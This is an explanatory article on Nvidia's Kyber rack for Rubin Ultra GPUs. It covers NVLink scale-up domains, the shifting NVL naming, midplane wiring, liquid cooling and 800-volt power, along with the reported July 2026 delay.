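# Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra and the circuit-board problems reported in July 2026

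## What is a rack-scale AI system, and what do names like NVL72 and NVL144 mean?

Kyber is a server rack that Nvidia, the largest supplier of AI chips, designed for a generation of processors named Rubin Ultra. It connects 144 of these processors tightly enough that software can treat them almost as one machine. The connections run through large printed circuit boards instead of the copper cables used in Nvidia's earlier racks. In July 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that the boards were too hard to manufacture and that the rack had been delayed from 2027 to 2028. Nvidia responded that its roadmap was intact.

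SemiAnalysis publishes a partly paywalled newsletter on chips and data centres. It also sells institutional research and part-by-part cost models of Nvidia's racks. Three of its writers say in *Nvidia* that cloud companies, chip makers and AI labs read that research (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2026).

### Dies, packages and racks

A GPU (graphics processing unit) is the kind of processor that does most of the arithmetic in AI. Chip makers print circuits onto a silicon wafer and cut it into pieces called dies. The printing machines can expose only a limited area at once, which caps the size of a die. To make a bigger processor, Nvidia mounts several dies side by side in one component, called a package. A package of the Rubin generation, which went into production in 2026, has two compute dies of about the maximum size and eight stacks of fast memory (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026, *Vera Rubin*).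 Nvidia presented a package with four such dies and sixteen stacks for Rubin's successor, Rubin Ultra (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025, *NVIDIA GTC 2025*). People in the industry usually mean the package when they say "GPU", but Nvidia dropped that convention for a while, which caused confusion.

Before 2024, the usual building block for Nvidia's customers was a server with eight GPUs. In a rack-scale system, the building block is the whole cabinet. One company designs the processors, switches, cabling, power supply and cooling together, and the buyer gets a single computer the size of a wardrobe. Nvidia's first rack-scale system to reach mass production came in 2024 with the Blackwell generation. Chu and colleagues note that Google's own AI chips were already in rack-scale systems by then.

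### A fast network inside, a slower one outside

Every GPU in such a rack connects to at least two networks. The first uses NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs. The GPUs it joins form the scale-up domain, and SemiAnalysis calls the number of GPUs in that domain the "world size". The second, the scale-out network, uses InfiniBand or Ethernet to join racks into clusters that can reach tens of thousands of GPUs.

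The published speeds of NVLink and the scale-out network are hard to compare because they use different units and count traffic differently. For Rubin, Nvidia gives NVLink as 3.6 terabytes per second per GPU, while *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) lists the connection between racks at 1.6 terabits per second per GPU, which is 0.2 terabytes because a byte is eight bits. Nvidia's NVLink figure also adds the traffic in both directions, whereas network engineers quote only one, as Patel and colleagues pointed out in 2025. In one direction, a Rubin GPU can send 1.8 terabytes per second over NVLink, nine times the 0.2 it can send over the scale-out network.

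Inside the rack, the GPUs connect to each other through NVLink switches, which are chips dedicated to routing traffic. Each Rubin GPU has 36 NVLink links that each carry 400 gigabits per second in each direction, and the rack has 36 switch chips, so each GPU has one link to every switch. Any GPU can therefore reach any other through a single switch chip and can spread a large transfer across all 36 at once.

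### Why large models gain from a bigger domain

Many of the largest AI models are mixtures of experts. Each layer of such a model contains many separate sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). The model can then be very large without using all of its experts for every token. But the experts do not fit on one GPU, so the GPUs that hold them have to exchange data.

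Suppose a toy model has eight experts in each layer, two on each of four GPUs. GPU 1 is processing a token from a user's conversation, and the router picks experts 4 and 7, which sit on GPUs 2 and 4. GPU 1 sends the token to both GPUs as a long list of numbers. The two experts do their calculations, their GPUs send the results back, and GPU 1 combines them and moves on to the next layer, where the router may well pick experts on other GPUs. Engineers call the outward trip "dispatch" and the return "combine". All four GPUs do this at the same time with their own users' tokens, so every GPU is sending data to every other GPU.

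An example with invented but reasonable numbers shows why the speed of the link matters. Suppose the list of numbers takes up 10 kilobytes, the model has 60 layers, each GPU serves 1,000 conversations at once, and the chosen experts always sit on other GPUs. To add one token to every conversation, a GPU must send out 2 × 10 kilobytes × 60 × 1,000, or 1.2 gigabytes, and on average it sends the same amount again in results for other GPUs' tokens. Sending the 2.4 gigabytes takes about 1.3 milliseconds over NVLink and 12 over the scale-out network. To show a user 50 tokens a second, the system must produce a new one every 20 milliseconds, and the computing has to fit into that time too. Software can hide part of the wait by computing on one batch while another is in transit, but there is much less waiting to hide with NVLink.

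Four GPUs would fit into any domain, but real models may have hundreds of experts in a layer. If an operator spreads them over more GPUs than the domain holds, part of this traffic has to use the slower network. The operator could instead stay inside a small domain by putting more experts on each GPU, but that leaves less memory for conversations.

A larger domain also makes inference more efficient. If *N* GPUs each contribute *T* tokens, and the router sends each token to *k* of *E* experts, the average expert receives *NTk/E* tokens per step. A GPU has to read an expert's parameters from memory whether one token needs them or a hundred, so it works more efficiently when each expert receives more tokens. Model designers have been raising *E* faster than *k*, and Patel and colleagues observe in their 2026 article that each expert then gets fewer tokens and the hardware is less well used.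 Doubling the domain from 72 to 144 GPUs doubles *N*, which recovers some of the lost efficiency.

Nvidia's own comparisons make it hard to tell how much a bigger domain helps in practice. The company credited the 72-GPU domain of its first Blackwell rack with a 15-fold gain in throughput over the older H200, but the chips had changed too. In July 2026 Nvidia reported that the cloud company CoreWeave had run DeepSeek-R1, a mixture-of-experts model, at ten times as many tokens per second per megawatt on a Rubin rack as on a Blackwell rack. Both racks have 72 GPUs, so gains of that size evidently don't require a bigger domain. A bigger domain may still help, but this result is a reason not to credit it with all of any headline gain.

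### Oberon, the 72-GPU rack

Both racks use a design named Oberon, which Kyber was supposed to improve on. In the Rubin version, 18 compute trays lie flat in the rack, each with four GPUs and two of Nvidia's Vera CPUs (general-purpose processors). Nine switch trays hold four NVLink switch chips each. The rack weighs about 4,000 pounds. Chu and colleagues put its power draw at up to 220 kilowatts, compared with 120 to 140 for the Blackwell version.

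The backplane, at the back of the rack, is the part that matters most for Kyber. It consists of four preassembled cartridges containing about 5,000 copper cables, more than two miles in total, and the trays plug into it from the front. *Nvidia's Optical Boogeyman* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) gives the exact count for the first Blackwell rack as 5,184, or 72 cables for each of 72 GPUs.

Rubin doubled the speed of NVLink with the same number of cables. Each cable contains a differential pair, two matched conductors that together carry one signal. Each pair carried data in only one direction in the Blackwell rack, but in the Rubin rack both ends transmit over the same pair at once. Each end receives the sum of the two signals and subtracts a copy of what it has just sent to recover the other end's signal. The subtraction has to be timed precisely, and the links tolerate less signal loss than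 before. The obvious alternative was to double the number of cables to 10,000, but Chu and colleagues write that 5,000 had already caused reliability problems in the Blackwell racks.

### Copper while it reaches

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has for years given the same reasons for using copper, even though optical fibre carries data much further. *Nvidia embraces optical scale-up as copper reaches limits* quotes him as saying that copper is "very cheap, and consumes zero power". It is also reliable because it has no active components. An optical link needs a transceiver at each end to turn electrical signals into light and back, and transceivers cost money, use power and sometimes fail.

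When Nvidia introduced the first Blackwell rack in 2024, Huang said that optics would have added 20 kilowatts for the NVLink connections alone. His figure is about right. The 72 GPUs could each send 7.2 terabits per second, or 518 in total. With an 800-gigabit transceiver at each end of every link, the rack would have needed 1,296 transceivers. Chu and colleagues estimate that a common 800-gigabit transceiver uses 16 to 17 watts, which makes 21 or 22 kilowatts in total, roughly a sixth of what the rack draws. The argument against optics has weakened a little since then, because co-packaged optics, which build the optical parts into the same package as the switch chip, use about 70% less power by the same analysts' estimate for scale-out networks.

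SiliconIndia's *Power-saving optical chip tech will need to wait for wider use* puts copper's range at a few metres at most. As a signal's frequency rises, the current crowds towards the surface of the conductor, which increases resistance, and the surrounding insulation absorbs more energy and turns it into heat. Faster signalling therefore shortens the usable length, other things being equal. Chu and colleagues credit Nvidia's two-way signalling with a reach of at least one metre, which is enough for a backplane but not for a row of racks.

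So the size of a copper domain depends on how many GPUs fit within a metre or two of their switches. Patel and colleagues describe Nvidia's approach as using copper wherever possible and optics only where necessary. Under that approach, the first way to fit more than 72 GPUs into one domain is to pack them more densely, which Kyber does by standing the compute trays on edge.

### What the numbers count

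The number after "NVL" is the number of GPUs in the scale-up domain, but Nvidia has changed how it counts them. At its developer conference in March 2025, Huang announced that the company would count dies instead of packages from Rubin on (HotHardware, *NVIDIA Lays Out Two-Year AI Roadmap With Beast Rubin GPU, Vera CPU*). The coming Rubin rack became "Vera Rubin NVL144", although it had 72 packages, like the Blackwell rack before it. In late December Nvidia went back to counting packages and renamed the rack "Vera Rubin NVL72".

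| Name | In use | Hardware | GPU packages | What Nvidia counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell NVL72 | from 2024 | one Oberon rack | 72 | packages |
| Vera Rubin NVL144 | March to December 2025 | one Oberon rack | 72 | dies (72 × 2) |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | from late December 2025 | the same Oberon rack | 72 | packages |
| Rubin Ultra NVL576, first meaning | from March 2025 | one Kyber rack | 144 | dies (144 × 4) |
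| Rubin Ultra NVL576, second meaning | from March 2026 | eight Oberon racks, joined partly by optical links | 576 | packages (8 × 72) |
| Kyber NVL144 | from March 2026 | one Kyber rack | 144 | packages |

"NVL576" is the most confusing name because it has two meanings, and the second system has four times as many packages as the first and does not use Kyber. "NVL144" is nearly as confusing. Tom's Hardware explains that in 2025 it meant an Oberon rack with 72 packages, while "Kyber NVL144" is a different rack with 144 packages. The older names also made Kyber look like a bigger step than it was. From "NVL144" to "NVL576", the number of packages in the domain only doubled, from 72 to 144. The number in the name quadrupled because the number of dies in each package also doubled, from two to four.

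Older pages can be inconsistent. A post that Nvidia published in October 2025 now has an editor's note explaining that "Vera Rubin NVL144" has become "Vera Rubin NVL72", yet it still describes Kyber as a rack for 576 Rubin Ultra GPUs, so it uses a package count for one rack and a die count for the other. "NVL1152" has also had two meanings. In 2025 Patel and colleagues used it for a possible Kyber rack with 288 four-die packages. Since March 2026 Nvidia has used it for eight Kyber racks with 144 packages each, planned for Feynman, the generation after Rubin Ultra.

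## How was the Kyber NVL144 rack designed?

Nvidia showed one version of Kyber at GTC, its annual developer conference, in March 2025 and another in March 2026. Both had 144 GPUs and a launch date in the second half of 2027, but Nvidia changed the arrangement of the compute blades (thin servers that stand on edge in the rack) and of the switch blades behind them.

### The 2025 prototype

Huang announced the rack in 2025 as the Rubin Ultra NVL576, a name based on its die count. According to Rev's transcript, *GTC Keynote with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*, he said it would arrive in the second half of 2027, use 600 kilowatts and contain 2.5 million parts. He put a Blackwell rack at 600,000 parts, and Nvidia counts 1.3 million in the Rubin version of Oberon. Data Center Dynamics reported Nvidia's claim that the new rack would have 14 times the performance of the Blackwell Ultra rack. Huang said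 he was announcing it more than two years ahead because customers have to arrange land, power and money for a data centre two or three years before the computers arrive.

The prototype on the exhibition floor had four compartments, which SemiAnalysis calls canisters. Each canister held 18 compute blades at the front, switch blades at the back and a midplane between them. Patel and colleagues count two GPUs and two Vera CPUs on each compute blade, for a total of 144 GPUs across the rack's 72 compute blades.

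Glenn Lockwood, who blogs about supercomputing hardware, counts differently in *GTC 2026 recap* (2026). He lists four GPU sockets per blade in 2025 and concludes that Kyber became half as dense a year later. He worked from what he saw and photographed at both shows and says he has no inside knowledge. On a separate reference page, he describes two details that support the count of four sockets. Each blade had four cold plates (the liquid-cooled blocks that sit on top of chips) at its GPU end, and a placard beside it advertised "up to 16 GPUs", which would fit four packages of four dies.

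But 72 blades with four packages each would make 288 packages, twice the 144 that Nvidia had announced, so only the SemiAnalysis count fits. The cold plates and the placard may have belonged to the 288-package rack that SemiAnalysis described as a possibility in 2025, though neither source makes that connection. If so, Nvidia kept the number of GPUs the same in 2026 by putting twice as many on each blade and using half as many blades.

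### The 2026 version

Nvidia (2026) presented the new layout in its keynote on 16 March 2026. Huang showed a compute blade, a midplane and a switch blade on stage, and described the arrangement as "compute in the front, NVLink switches in the back". He said Kyber would connect 144 GPUs in one NVLink domain, with the midplane replacing Oberon's cables.

Huang gave no date for Rubin Ultra when he showed the blade or went through the roadmap. heise online's *Kyber Rack* (2026) still listed a start in the second half of 2027, while Shilov's *Nvidia demonstrates Rubin Ultra tray, the world's first AI GPU* gave only "sometime in 2027". The GPU was unfinished. Huang said it was "taping out", the stage when a chip designer sends the finished design to the factory for the first samples. Covers hid the places for the GPUs on the blade Nvidia showed, and heise online presumed that no finished samples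 existed yet.

| | March 2025 | March 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Rubin Ultra NVL576 | Kyber NVL144 | Nvidia |
| Launch | second half of 2027 | second half of 2027 | Nvidia in 2025, press reports in 2026 |
| Canisters per rack | 4 | 2 | display units |
| Compute blades per canister | 18 | 18 | Nvidia and display units |
| Compute blades per rack | 72 | 36 | display units |
| GPU packages per blade | 2 | 4 | SemiAnalysis's count |
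| CPUs per blade | 2 | 2 | SemiAnalysis's count |
| GPU packages per rack | 144 | 144 | Nvidia |
| Switch blades per rack | probably 24 | 12 | observers' counts |
| Switch chips per blade | probably 3 | 6 | observers' counts |
| Switch chips per rack | probably 72 | 72 | observers' counts |
| Power per rack | 600 kW | not restated | Nvidia |

The CPU total is less certain than the GPU total. Lockwood saw two CPU cold plates on the 2025 blade, and two CPUs on each of that rack's 72 blades would make 144. But heise online gives 72 CPUs for the 2025 rack, the same as in 2026.

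The switch counts are even less certain. For the 2025 design, Lockwood found eight blades at the back of each canister and inferred that six were NVLink switches, because the other two had different ports and looked like management hardware. A reader of his blog counted three switch chips on each switch blade, which gives 72 for the rack. In 2026, Patel and colleagues describe a blade twice as tall, with six seventh-generation NVLink chips, three on each of two circuit boards. The new blade looks rather like two of the old ones joined together. It spans both canisters and plugs into both midplanes.

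Patel and colleagues give the 2026 rack 12 of these blades, whereas Lockwood guesses six. The number depends on how much traffic one switch chip can handle. Kyber has twice as many GPUs as Oberon, and a Rubin Ultra GPU was to have the same NVLink speed as a Rubin GPU, so Kyber needs twice the switching capacity. Oberon has 36 switch chips. If the new chip has the same capacity as the old one, Kyber needs 72 chips, on 12 blades of six. If the new chip has double the capacity, 36 chips on six blades would be enough. Patel and colleagues' figure of 72 assumes that the capacity is unchanged. They report that all the evidence from suppliers pointed to this, but they found it illogical and believed Nvidia would double the capacity.

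They also warn that their details come from Kyber prototypes built around Rubin, and that Nvidia would redo the design for Rubin Ultra. The switch blade in their photographs had 12 connectors, but they expected the production version to have six denser ones. The network ports on the compute blade are also unclear. Lockwood lists "2 (or 4?)" network cards per blade for 2026, compared with four the year before. The table is best read as a description of two exhibits, and its most dependable number is the 144 GPUs.

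In a smaller change that affects repairs, Nvidia moved the pins from the midplane, where they were in the 2025 prototype, to the blades in 2026, and moved the sockets from the blades to the midplane. Lockwood, who had worried about bent pins in 2025, approves because a technician could now remove the blade with the bent pin and leave the midplane in place. He is less happy about the size of the new switch blade. If the rack has only six of them, removing one takes away about 17% of the NVLink bandwidth, and an operator has to buy spare switches six at a time. With 12 blades, the loss would be about 8%. Nvidia said that Rubin Ultra would keep running with some switches down.

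### Why the blades stand on edge

Packing GPUs closely enough to connect them with copper also concentrates their power, which Nvidia's *Building the 800 VDC Ecosystem for Efficient, Scalable AI Factories* calls a "performance-density trap". From Hopper to Blackwell, power per GPU rose by 75%, but rack power density rose 3.4-fold because the NVLink domain grew to 72 GPUs.

Oberon's 27 trays form one tall stack, with cables running up and down the back. Doubling the rack this way would take 54 trays. Even if a cabinet could hold them, the trays at the ends of the stack would be much further from the switches in other trays.

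Kyber moves the switches out of the stack and puts them behind the GPUs. Eighteen compute blades stand side by side across a canister, an arrangement Nvidia compares to books on a shelf. Each 2026 blade has four NVLink connectors in a vertical line down its rear edge, one for each GPU. The 18 blades therefore form a grid of 72 connectors, small enough to plug into one face of a single board, and the switch blades plug into the other face. Signals no longer have to travel most of the height of the rack in cables, but the board has to replace several thousand cables.

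The front edge of each blade is reserved for connections that leave the rack and parts a technician may need to reach. On the 2025 blade, Lockwood identified four slots for solid-state drives, four large network ports, two smaller ones and a socket for the management network.

### Cooling a blade without fans

A blade this crowded has no room for large heatsinks, and fans could not remove this much heat anyway. Water absorbs about 4.2 kilojoules per kilogram for each degree it warms, so if the coolant warms by 10°C on its way through a 600-kilowatt rack, the rack needs roughly 14 litres of water a second. Air cooling would need about 50 cubic metres a second. To pass through a cabinet front of 1.2 square metres, the air would have to move at more than 40 metres a second, which is faster than the wind in a minimal hurricane.

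Nvidia therefore cools everything in Kyber with liquid. Data Center Dynamics quotes the company as saying that the design has no fans, whereas the Blackwell racks still had some for parts without cold plates. (The Rubin version of Oberon has since lost its fans as well.)

Lockwood's description of the 2025 blade shows roughly how the liquid cooling works. Liquid enters through a connector at the rear, beside the NVLink connectors. What appears to be a manifold in the middle of the blade divides the flow among the cold plates on the GPUs and CPUs. Heat passes from each chip through its metal plate into the liquid flowing inside. The drives and network transceivers at the front are too small and scattered for cold plates, so copper heat pipes carry their heat to the liquid. The warmed liquid leaves the blade, and a heat exchanger outside the rack transfers the heat to the building's water.

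Nvidia designs its current racks to take liquid coolant at 45°C, and says that in many climates outside air can then do the final cooling without compressors. It describes Kyber as the next member of the same rack family, so Kyber probably uses the same temperature, although Nvidia has not said so.

In 2025 Nvidia showed Kyber with a sidecar, a second cabinet of the same size for power and cooling. Data Center Dynamics pointed out that Kyber's 600 kilowatts therefore took up the floor space of two racks, whereas one set of support equipment can serve many Blackwell racks. That works out to 300 kilowatts per cabinet for Kyber and a little under 120 for Blackwell, so Kyber's power density was about two and a half times Blackwell's, rather than the five times found by comparing the racks alone.

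### Was it still a 600-kilowatt rack?

Huang used the 600-kilowatt figure more than once in 2025. Later in the same keynote, he said that ten Rubin Ultra racks amounted to six megawatts. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shows off Rubin Ultra with 600,000-Watt Kyber racks and infrastructure* reports that he also confirmed 600 kilowatts as an upper limit in a question session.

He gave no power figure when he showed Kyber in 2026, and Nvidia's technical article on its new racks doesn't give one either. Lockwood, who also noticed the omission, suggested that the new rack might be closer to 300 kilowatts, partly because it seemed to have lost half its density and partly because he doubted that the big cloud companies had had time to build for 600.

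The guess looks too low. If the number of GPUs did not change, the first reason no longer applies. At 300 kilowatts, each of the 144 packages would also account for about 2.1 kilowatts, including its share of the CPUs and switches, compared with about 3.1 in the Rubin rack at up to 220 kilowatts. A Rubin Ultra package with four compute dies would then have had to use a third less power than a Rubin package with two. At 600 kilowatts, each package would account for about 4.2 kilowatts, which is more plausible. This argument depends on the four-die package that Nvidia was planning in March 2026, and a smaller GPU would change the result.

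The power equipment at the 2026 show is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Lockwood describes a sidecar made by APC with seven 110-kilowatt power units. If one is a spare, the other six supply 660 kilowatts, enough for the original Kyber. However, APC may have designed the sidecar before hearing of any change.

### Why Kyber needed 800 volts

Inside today's racks, power travels as direct current at about 54 volts. Units called power shelves convert the building's alternating current, and a thick copper bar, the busbar, carries the result to the trays. The trouble at 600 kilowatts is the current, which is power divided by voltage:

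- at 54 volts, 600,000 ÷ 54 ≈ 11,100 amps
- at 800 volts, 600,000 ÷ 800 = 750 amps

Nvidia's newest busbars are liquid-cooled and carry up to 5,000 amps. At 54 volts, that comes to 270 kilowatts, enough for a Rubin rack but less than half of what Kyber was supposed to draw. The heat lost in a conductor also rises with the square of the current, so the same piece of copper would waste about 220 times as much power at 11,100 amps as at 750. In practice, engineers would use much thicker copper at the lower voltage and would have to find room for it.

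In a 2025 article on the change to 800 volts, Nvidia estimated that a future one-megawatt rack still using 54 volts could need a busbar weighing up to 200 kilograms. Its power shelves, of which a Blackwell rack has up to eight, could take up 64 units of rack height, or about 2.8 metres, leaving no room for computers. These figures overstate Kyber's problem because they are for a considerably higher-power rack, but 600 kilowatts already exceeded the existing system's busbar limit.

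In an 800-volt system, equipment outside the compute rack, either in a sidecar or further back in the building, converts alternating current to direct current. The rack distributes the direct current at 800 volts to each blade, where a converter right beside the GPU reduces the voltage by a factor of 64, to about 12 volts. The current is then large again (a GPU drawing 4 kilowatts at 12 volts needs more than 300 amps), but it only has to cross a short stretch of circuit board. Nvidia says that reducing the voltage in one step takes 26% less board area than doing it in several, which is useful on a blade with four GPUs.

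The power supply also has to cope with sudden changes in demand. During training, thousands of GPUs compute at once and then exchange data at once, and according to Nvidia a rack's draw can swing between about 30% and 100% of its maximum within milliseconds. For Kyber that would be a jump from 180 to 600 kilowatts. Nvidia wants capacitors near the racks to absorb the fastest swings and large batteries at the grid connection to absorb the slower ones. Lockwood thinks the five battery units in APC's sidecar were there mostly to protect upstream equipment from these swings, and less to keep the GPUs running in a power cut.

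All this made Kyber a bigger commitment for customers than another Oberon rack. Nvidia planned for full-scale production of 800-volt data centres at the same time as Kyber, in 2027, and by October 2025 Foxconn was building a 40-megawatt site in Taiwan for the new voltage. Cloud companies including CoreWeave and Oracle were designing for it too. Huang said in March 2026 that Oberon would remain available for customers who did not want to change their buildings.

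By the summer of 2026 Nvidia also had a plan for existing buildings. Nvidia's *Why Scaling AI Compute Performance Requires a New Power Architecture* (2026) describes a power rack, due in the second half of that year, that takes a building's ordinary alternating current and supplies 800 volts to the compute racks in its row. For new sites, a central unit for each row was to follow in 2027 and supply up to two megawatts, enough for three Kyber racks at 600 kilowatts each.

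## How does the midplane connect 144 GPUs?

A Kyber blade exchanges data with the other 35 blades through the midplane. Each of the two canisters has its own midplane, a passive board with no chips, only copper lines that connect each socket on the front to the correct sockets on the back.

### From one GPU to another

Suppose that a GPU in the upper canister has to send a token to an expert on a GPU in the lower one. Patel and colleagues described the wiring of the March 2026 prototypes in enough detail to follow the signal:

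1. The GPU sends the data as voltage changes on a differential pair, which runs through the blade's circuit board to a connector at the rear edge. Each GPU has its own connector with room for 80 pairs, and uses 72 of them.
2. The connector plugs into the upper midplane. A trace, which is a flat copper line inside the board, carries the signal across to a socket on the other face.
3. A switch blade plugs into that socket. From its connector, a thin copper cable runs above the switch blade's own circuit board to one of six switch chips.
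4. The chip reads the destination and sends the data out again on the pair that leads to the right GPU.
5. Another cable takes the signal to the lower midplane, which passes it to the receiving GPU's blade.

The two midplanes have no direct connection, so the canisters connect only through the switch blades, which plug into both midplanes. Lockwood could not work out from the 2025 prototype how its four canisters would connect to each other, but the 2026 design uses a taller switch blade to connect its canisters. Even two GPUs on the same blade have to communicate through a switch, because all 72 of a GPU's pairs lead to switches.

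The switch chip also receives the data and retransmits it, so losses don't build up over the whole trip. The difficult part is a single leg between a GPU and a switch chip, where the signal has to stay readable through the blade's board, two connectors, the midplane and a cable, with nothing to restore it along the way.

### One pair from every GPU to every switch chip

Each pair carries 200 gigabits per second in each direction. A GPU's 72 pairs therefore give it 14.4 terabits per second each way, or 1.8 terabytes, the same as a Rubin GPU in an Oberon rack. A switch chip has 144 ports of 200 gigabits, or 28.8 terabits per second each way. The two ends of the network match:

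- 144 GPUs × 72 pairs = 10,368 pairs
- 72 switch chips × 144 ports = 10,368 ports

Exactly one pair therefore connects each GPU to each switch chip. A GPU can send 72 megabytes to another GPU in about 40 microseconds by sending one megabyte over each of its pairs. Over a single pair, the transfer would take 2.9 milliseconds.

This requires narrower ports than Oberon's. In the Rubin version of Oberon, two pairs make up one 400-gigabit port, and a switch chip has 72 ports, one for each GPU. A chip with the same ports could connect to only 72 of Kyber's 144 GPUs. If Kyber used 36 chips with twice the capacity, each GPU would have two pairs to each chip, but the midplanes would carry the same number of pairs, because that number depends only on the GPUs.

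Each midplane serves the 72 GPUs of one canister, so it carries 72 × 72, or 5,184, active pairs. An Oberon rack has the same number of cables, so each midplane does the job of a complete Oberon backplane. On the midplane's other face, twelve switch blades use three connectors each, for a total of 36. Each connector has 152 pairs, of which 144 are active, which again gives 5,184.

Lockwood provides a partly independent check by counting the sockets and pins in photographs of the 2025 prototype. He found 72 connector housings on the compute side of a midplane, each with 152 pins, or 76 pairs. (The 152 in the previous paragraph refers to pairs, not pins.) The housings hold 10,944 pins in total, or 5,472 pairs, and 5,184 active pairs would fill 95% of them. A reader of his blog noticed that the switch connectors fit eight pairs in a row, while the compute connectors fit four. With the same 19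 rows, a switch connector would hold 152 pairs, the figure Patel and colleagues give.

The agreement is weaker than it looks because Lockwood's count comes from the 2025 prototype. That rack had four midplanes, and by SemiAnalysis's count each served only 36 GPUs, which would need 2,592 pairs if every pair worked in both directions. The prototype had about twice that many. Nvidia may have designed it for one-way signalling, which would require 5,184 pairs, or left room for twice as many GPUs. Lockwood's count therefore shows that a board can physically hold this many connections, but not how many the 2026 board uses. His estimate of more than 87,000 NVLink pins per rack is also for the older design. With two midplanes and the connectors that Patel and colleagues expect, the total would be about 45,000.

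### Do the blades meet at right angles?

Nvidia also calls the midplane the orthogonal backplane, which suggests an old design from network equipment. In that design, the front boards stand upright and the back boards lie flat, so every front board crosses every back board at one point. A connector at each crossing joins the two boards directly, so no signal has to travel sideways.

Kyber's blade and chip counts would suit this arrangement. Each compute blade has four GPUs and each switch blade has six switch chips, which makes 24 GPU-to-chip pairs wherever two blades cross. Eighteen upright compute blades would cross 12 flat switch blades at 216 points, for a total of 5,184 pairs. *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料*, an article by 龙 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes roughly this layout, with compute trays and switch trays joined at 90 degrees.

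But the blades that Nvidia exhibited don't cross at right angles. Lockwood reports that both kinds stood upright in 2025, and contrasts Kyber with HPE's Cray EX supercomputers, whose compute and switch blades do cross at right angles and so need no midplane. The programmer jazracherif (2026), in *GTC 2026 Keynote — Part 3*, noted that the new switch tray was also vertical. The 2026 layout practically requires this because the canisters sit one above the other. An upright switch blade reaches both midplanes, whereas a flat one behind the upper canister couldn't touch the lower midplane. "Orthogonal" therefore describes the board better than the blades, since the board is at right angles to everything that plugs into it.

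Parallel blades lose the benefit of the trick. A compute blade at the left edge of the canister is far from the switch blade at the right edge, yet 24 pairs have to run between them. Moving the blades around can't eliminate these long routes, because every compute blade has to connect to every switch blade. The midplane therefore needs thousands of traces that cross over one another on different layers, which accounts for much of the difficulty in making it.

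### Two signals on one pair

All these counts assume that each pair carries data both ways at once, as in the Rubin version of Oberon, where each end subtracts its own outgoing signal. If the GPU sends a signal of +3 while a signal of −1 arrives from the switch, the GPU's end of the pair is at +2. A circuit called a hybrid then subtracts the +3 to leave −1.

The arriving signal is much weaker than the outgoing one. If it has shrunk to a tenth of its original height, an error of 1% in the subtracted copy is as large as 10% of the signal the GPU has to read. The copy's timing must be just as precise. If each voltage step stands for two bits, as is usual at these speeds, a new step comes every 10 picoseconds, and Chu and colleagues warn that a slight delay in the copy can bring down the link.

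Reflections make the problem worse. Connectors and vias (the plated holes that carry a signal between layers of a board) reflect a little of the signal back to the end that sent it. On a two-way pair, that end is also receiving, so the reflection interferes with the incoming data. A one-way pair avoids this because its sending end has no receiver.

Two-way signalling also explains a confusing figure in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026), which refers to "448 Gb/s-class signaling" on the midplane. Chu and colleagues get 448 by adding the two directions of a Rubin link, each with a raw rate of 224 gigabits per second, of which about 200 is useful data. A pair that sent 448 gigabits per second in one direction would be much harder to build, and Patel and colleagues write that Nvidia has not managed it.

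### Would a cabled version have needed 20,000 cables?

The same Tom's Hardware article says Kyber uses a board because a cabled version would need "upward of 20,000 discrete cables", but it names no source. 龙 gives the same figure and credits an unnamed technical analysis.

The figure of 20,736 cables is about twice what the rack that Patel and colleagues describe would need. An Oberon cable contains one pair of wires, so a Kyber rack wired the same way would need 10,368 cables. It would need 20,736 only if each direction had its own pair, and Nvidia had already stopped doing that with Rubin. Patel and colleagues do give the number 20,736, but for a possible pair of linked Kyber racks with 288 GPUs, so somebody may have applied it to the wrong rack.

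The correction doesn't weaken the argument for a board much. A cabled Kyber would still have had more than 10,000 cables, and half that number had already caused reliability problems in the Blackwell racks.

### Why the switch blades still contain cables

Kyber's midplane is "cable-free", as Nvidia says, but the rack's switch blades contain flyover cables, which carry signals over a circuit board instead of through it. Patel and colleagues say Nvidia needs them because the distances are too long for circuit-board traces.

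The reason is the layout of the blade. Each switch chip has 24 pairs going to each of the blade's six connectors, three of which plug into the upper midplane and three into the lower. Wherever a chip sits, some of its connectors are in the other half of the blade. The six chips are also on two separate circuit boards, so some signals would have to cross between boards. GPUs are easier to connect because each has a single connector. Patel and colleagues add that the switch chips sit further back from the midplane to leave room for the cable.

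Every NVLink pair in the rack goes through one of these flyover cables, so the 12 switch blades contain 10,368 such pairs, or 864 each. The switch trays in a Rubin Oberon rack use no flyover cables for NVLink because those signals run through a 32-layer board.

| | Blackwell in Oberon | Rubin in Oberon | Kyber, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU packages | 72 | 72 | 144 |
| NVLink speed per GPU, each way | 7.2 Tbit/s | 14.4 Tbit/s | 14.4 Tbit/s |
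| Data on each pair | 200 Gbit/s, one way | 200 Gbit/s, both ways | 200 Gbit/s, both ways |
| Pairs per GPU | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| Pairs per rack | 5,184 | 5,184 | 10,368 |
| Link between compute and switches | cable backplane | cable backplane | two midplanes |
| NVLink wiring inside the switch trays or blades | flyover cables in the first version | circuit board | flyover cables |

Kyber therefore has no fewer cabled pairs per GPU than Oberon. Lockwood recognized this when he described the new switch tray as a switch and a cable backplane in one. Nvidia benefits because the cables are now inside a blade, where a factory can install and test them before anyone assembles the rack. A Kyber rack with both a cable backplane and these flyovers would contain 20,736 lengths of cable, which is another possible source of the trade-press figure.

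Co-packaged copper would improve the last few centimetres of the route. With an ordinary flyover cable, the signal passes from the chip's package through solder joints into the main board, then follows a short trace to the cable's socket. Near-packaged copper puts that socket right beside the package. Co-packaged copper puts it on the package, so the signal goes from the chip into the cable without passing through the main board.

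Patel and colleagues first present the co-packaged version as a fallback if the near-packaged one doesn't work, but then say that Nvidia was telling suppliers to go straight to it. The reason is the loss budget, which is the total loss between the two chips that a receiver can tolerate. Reducing loss at the switch leaves more of that budget for the midplane. Co-packaged copper would not reduce the number of traces in the midplane, though. It also ties the cable sockets to the switch chip, the most expensive part on the blade, so a bad socket could mean replacing the chip.

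### What the board gains and loses against cables

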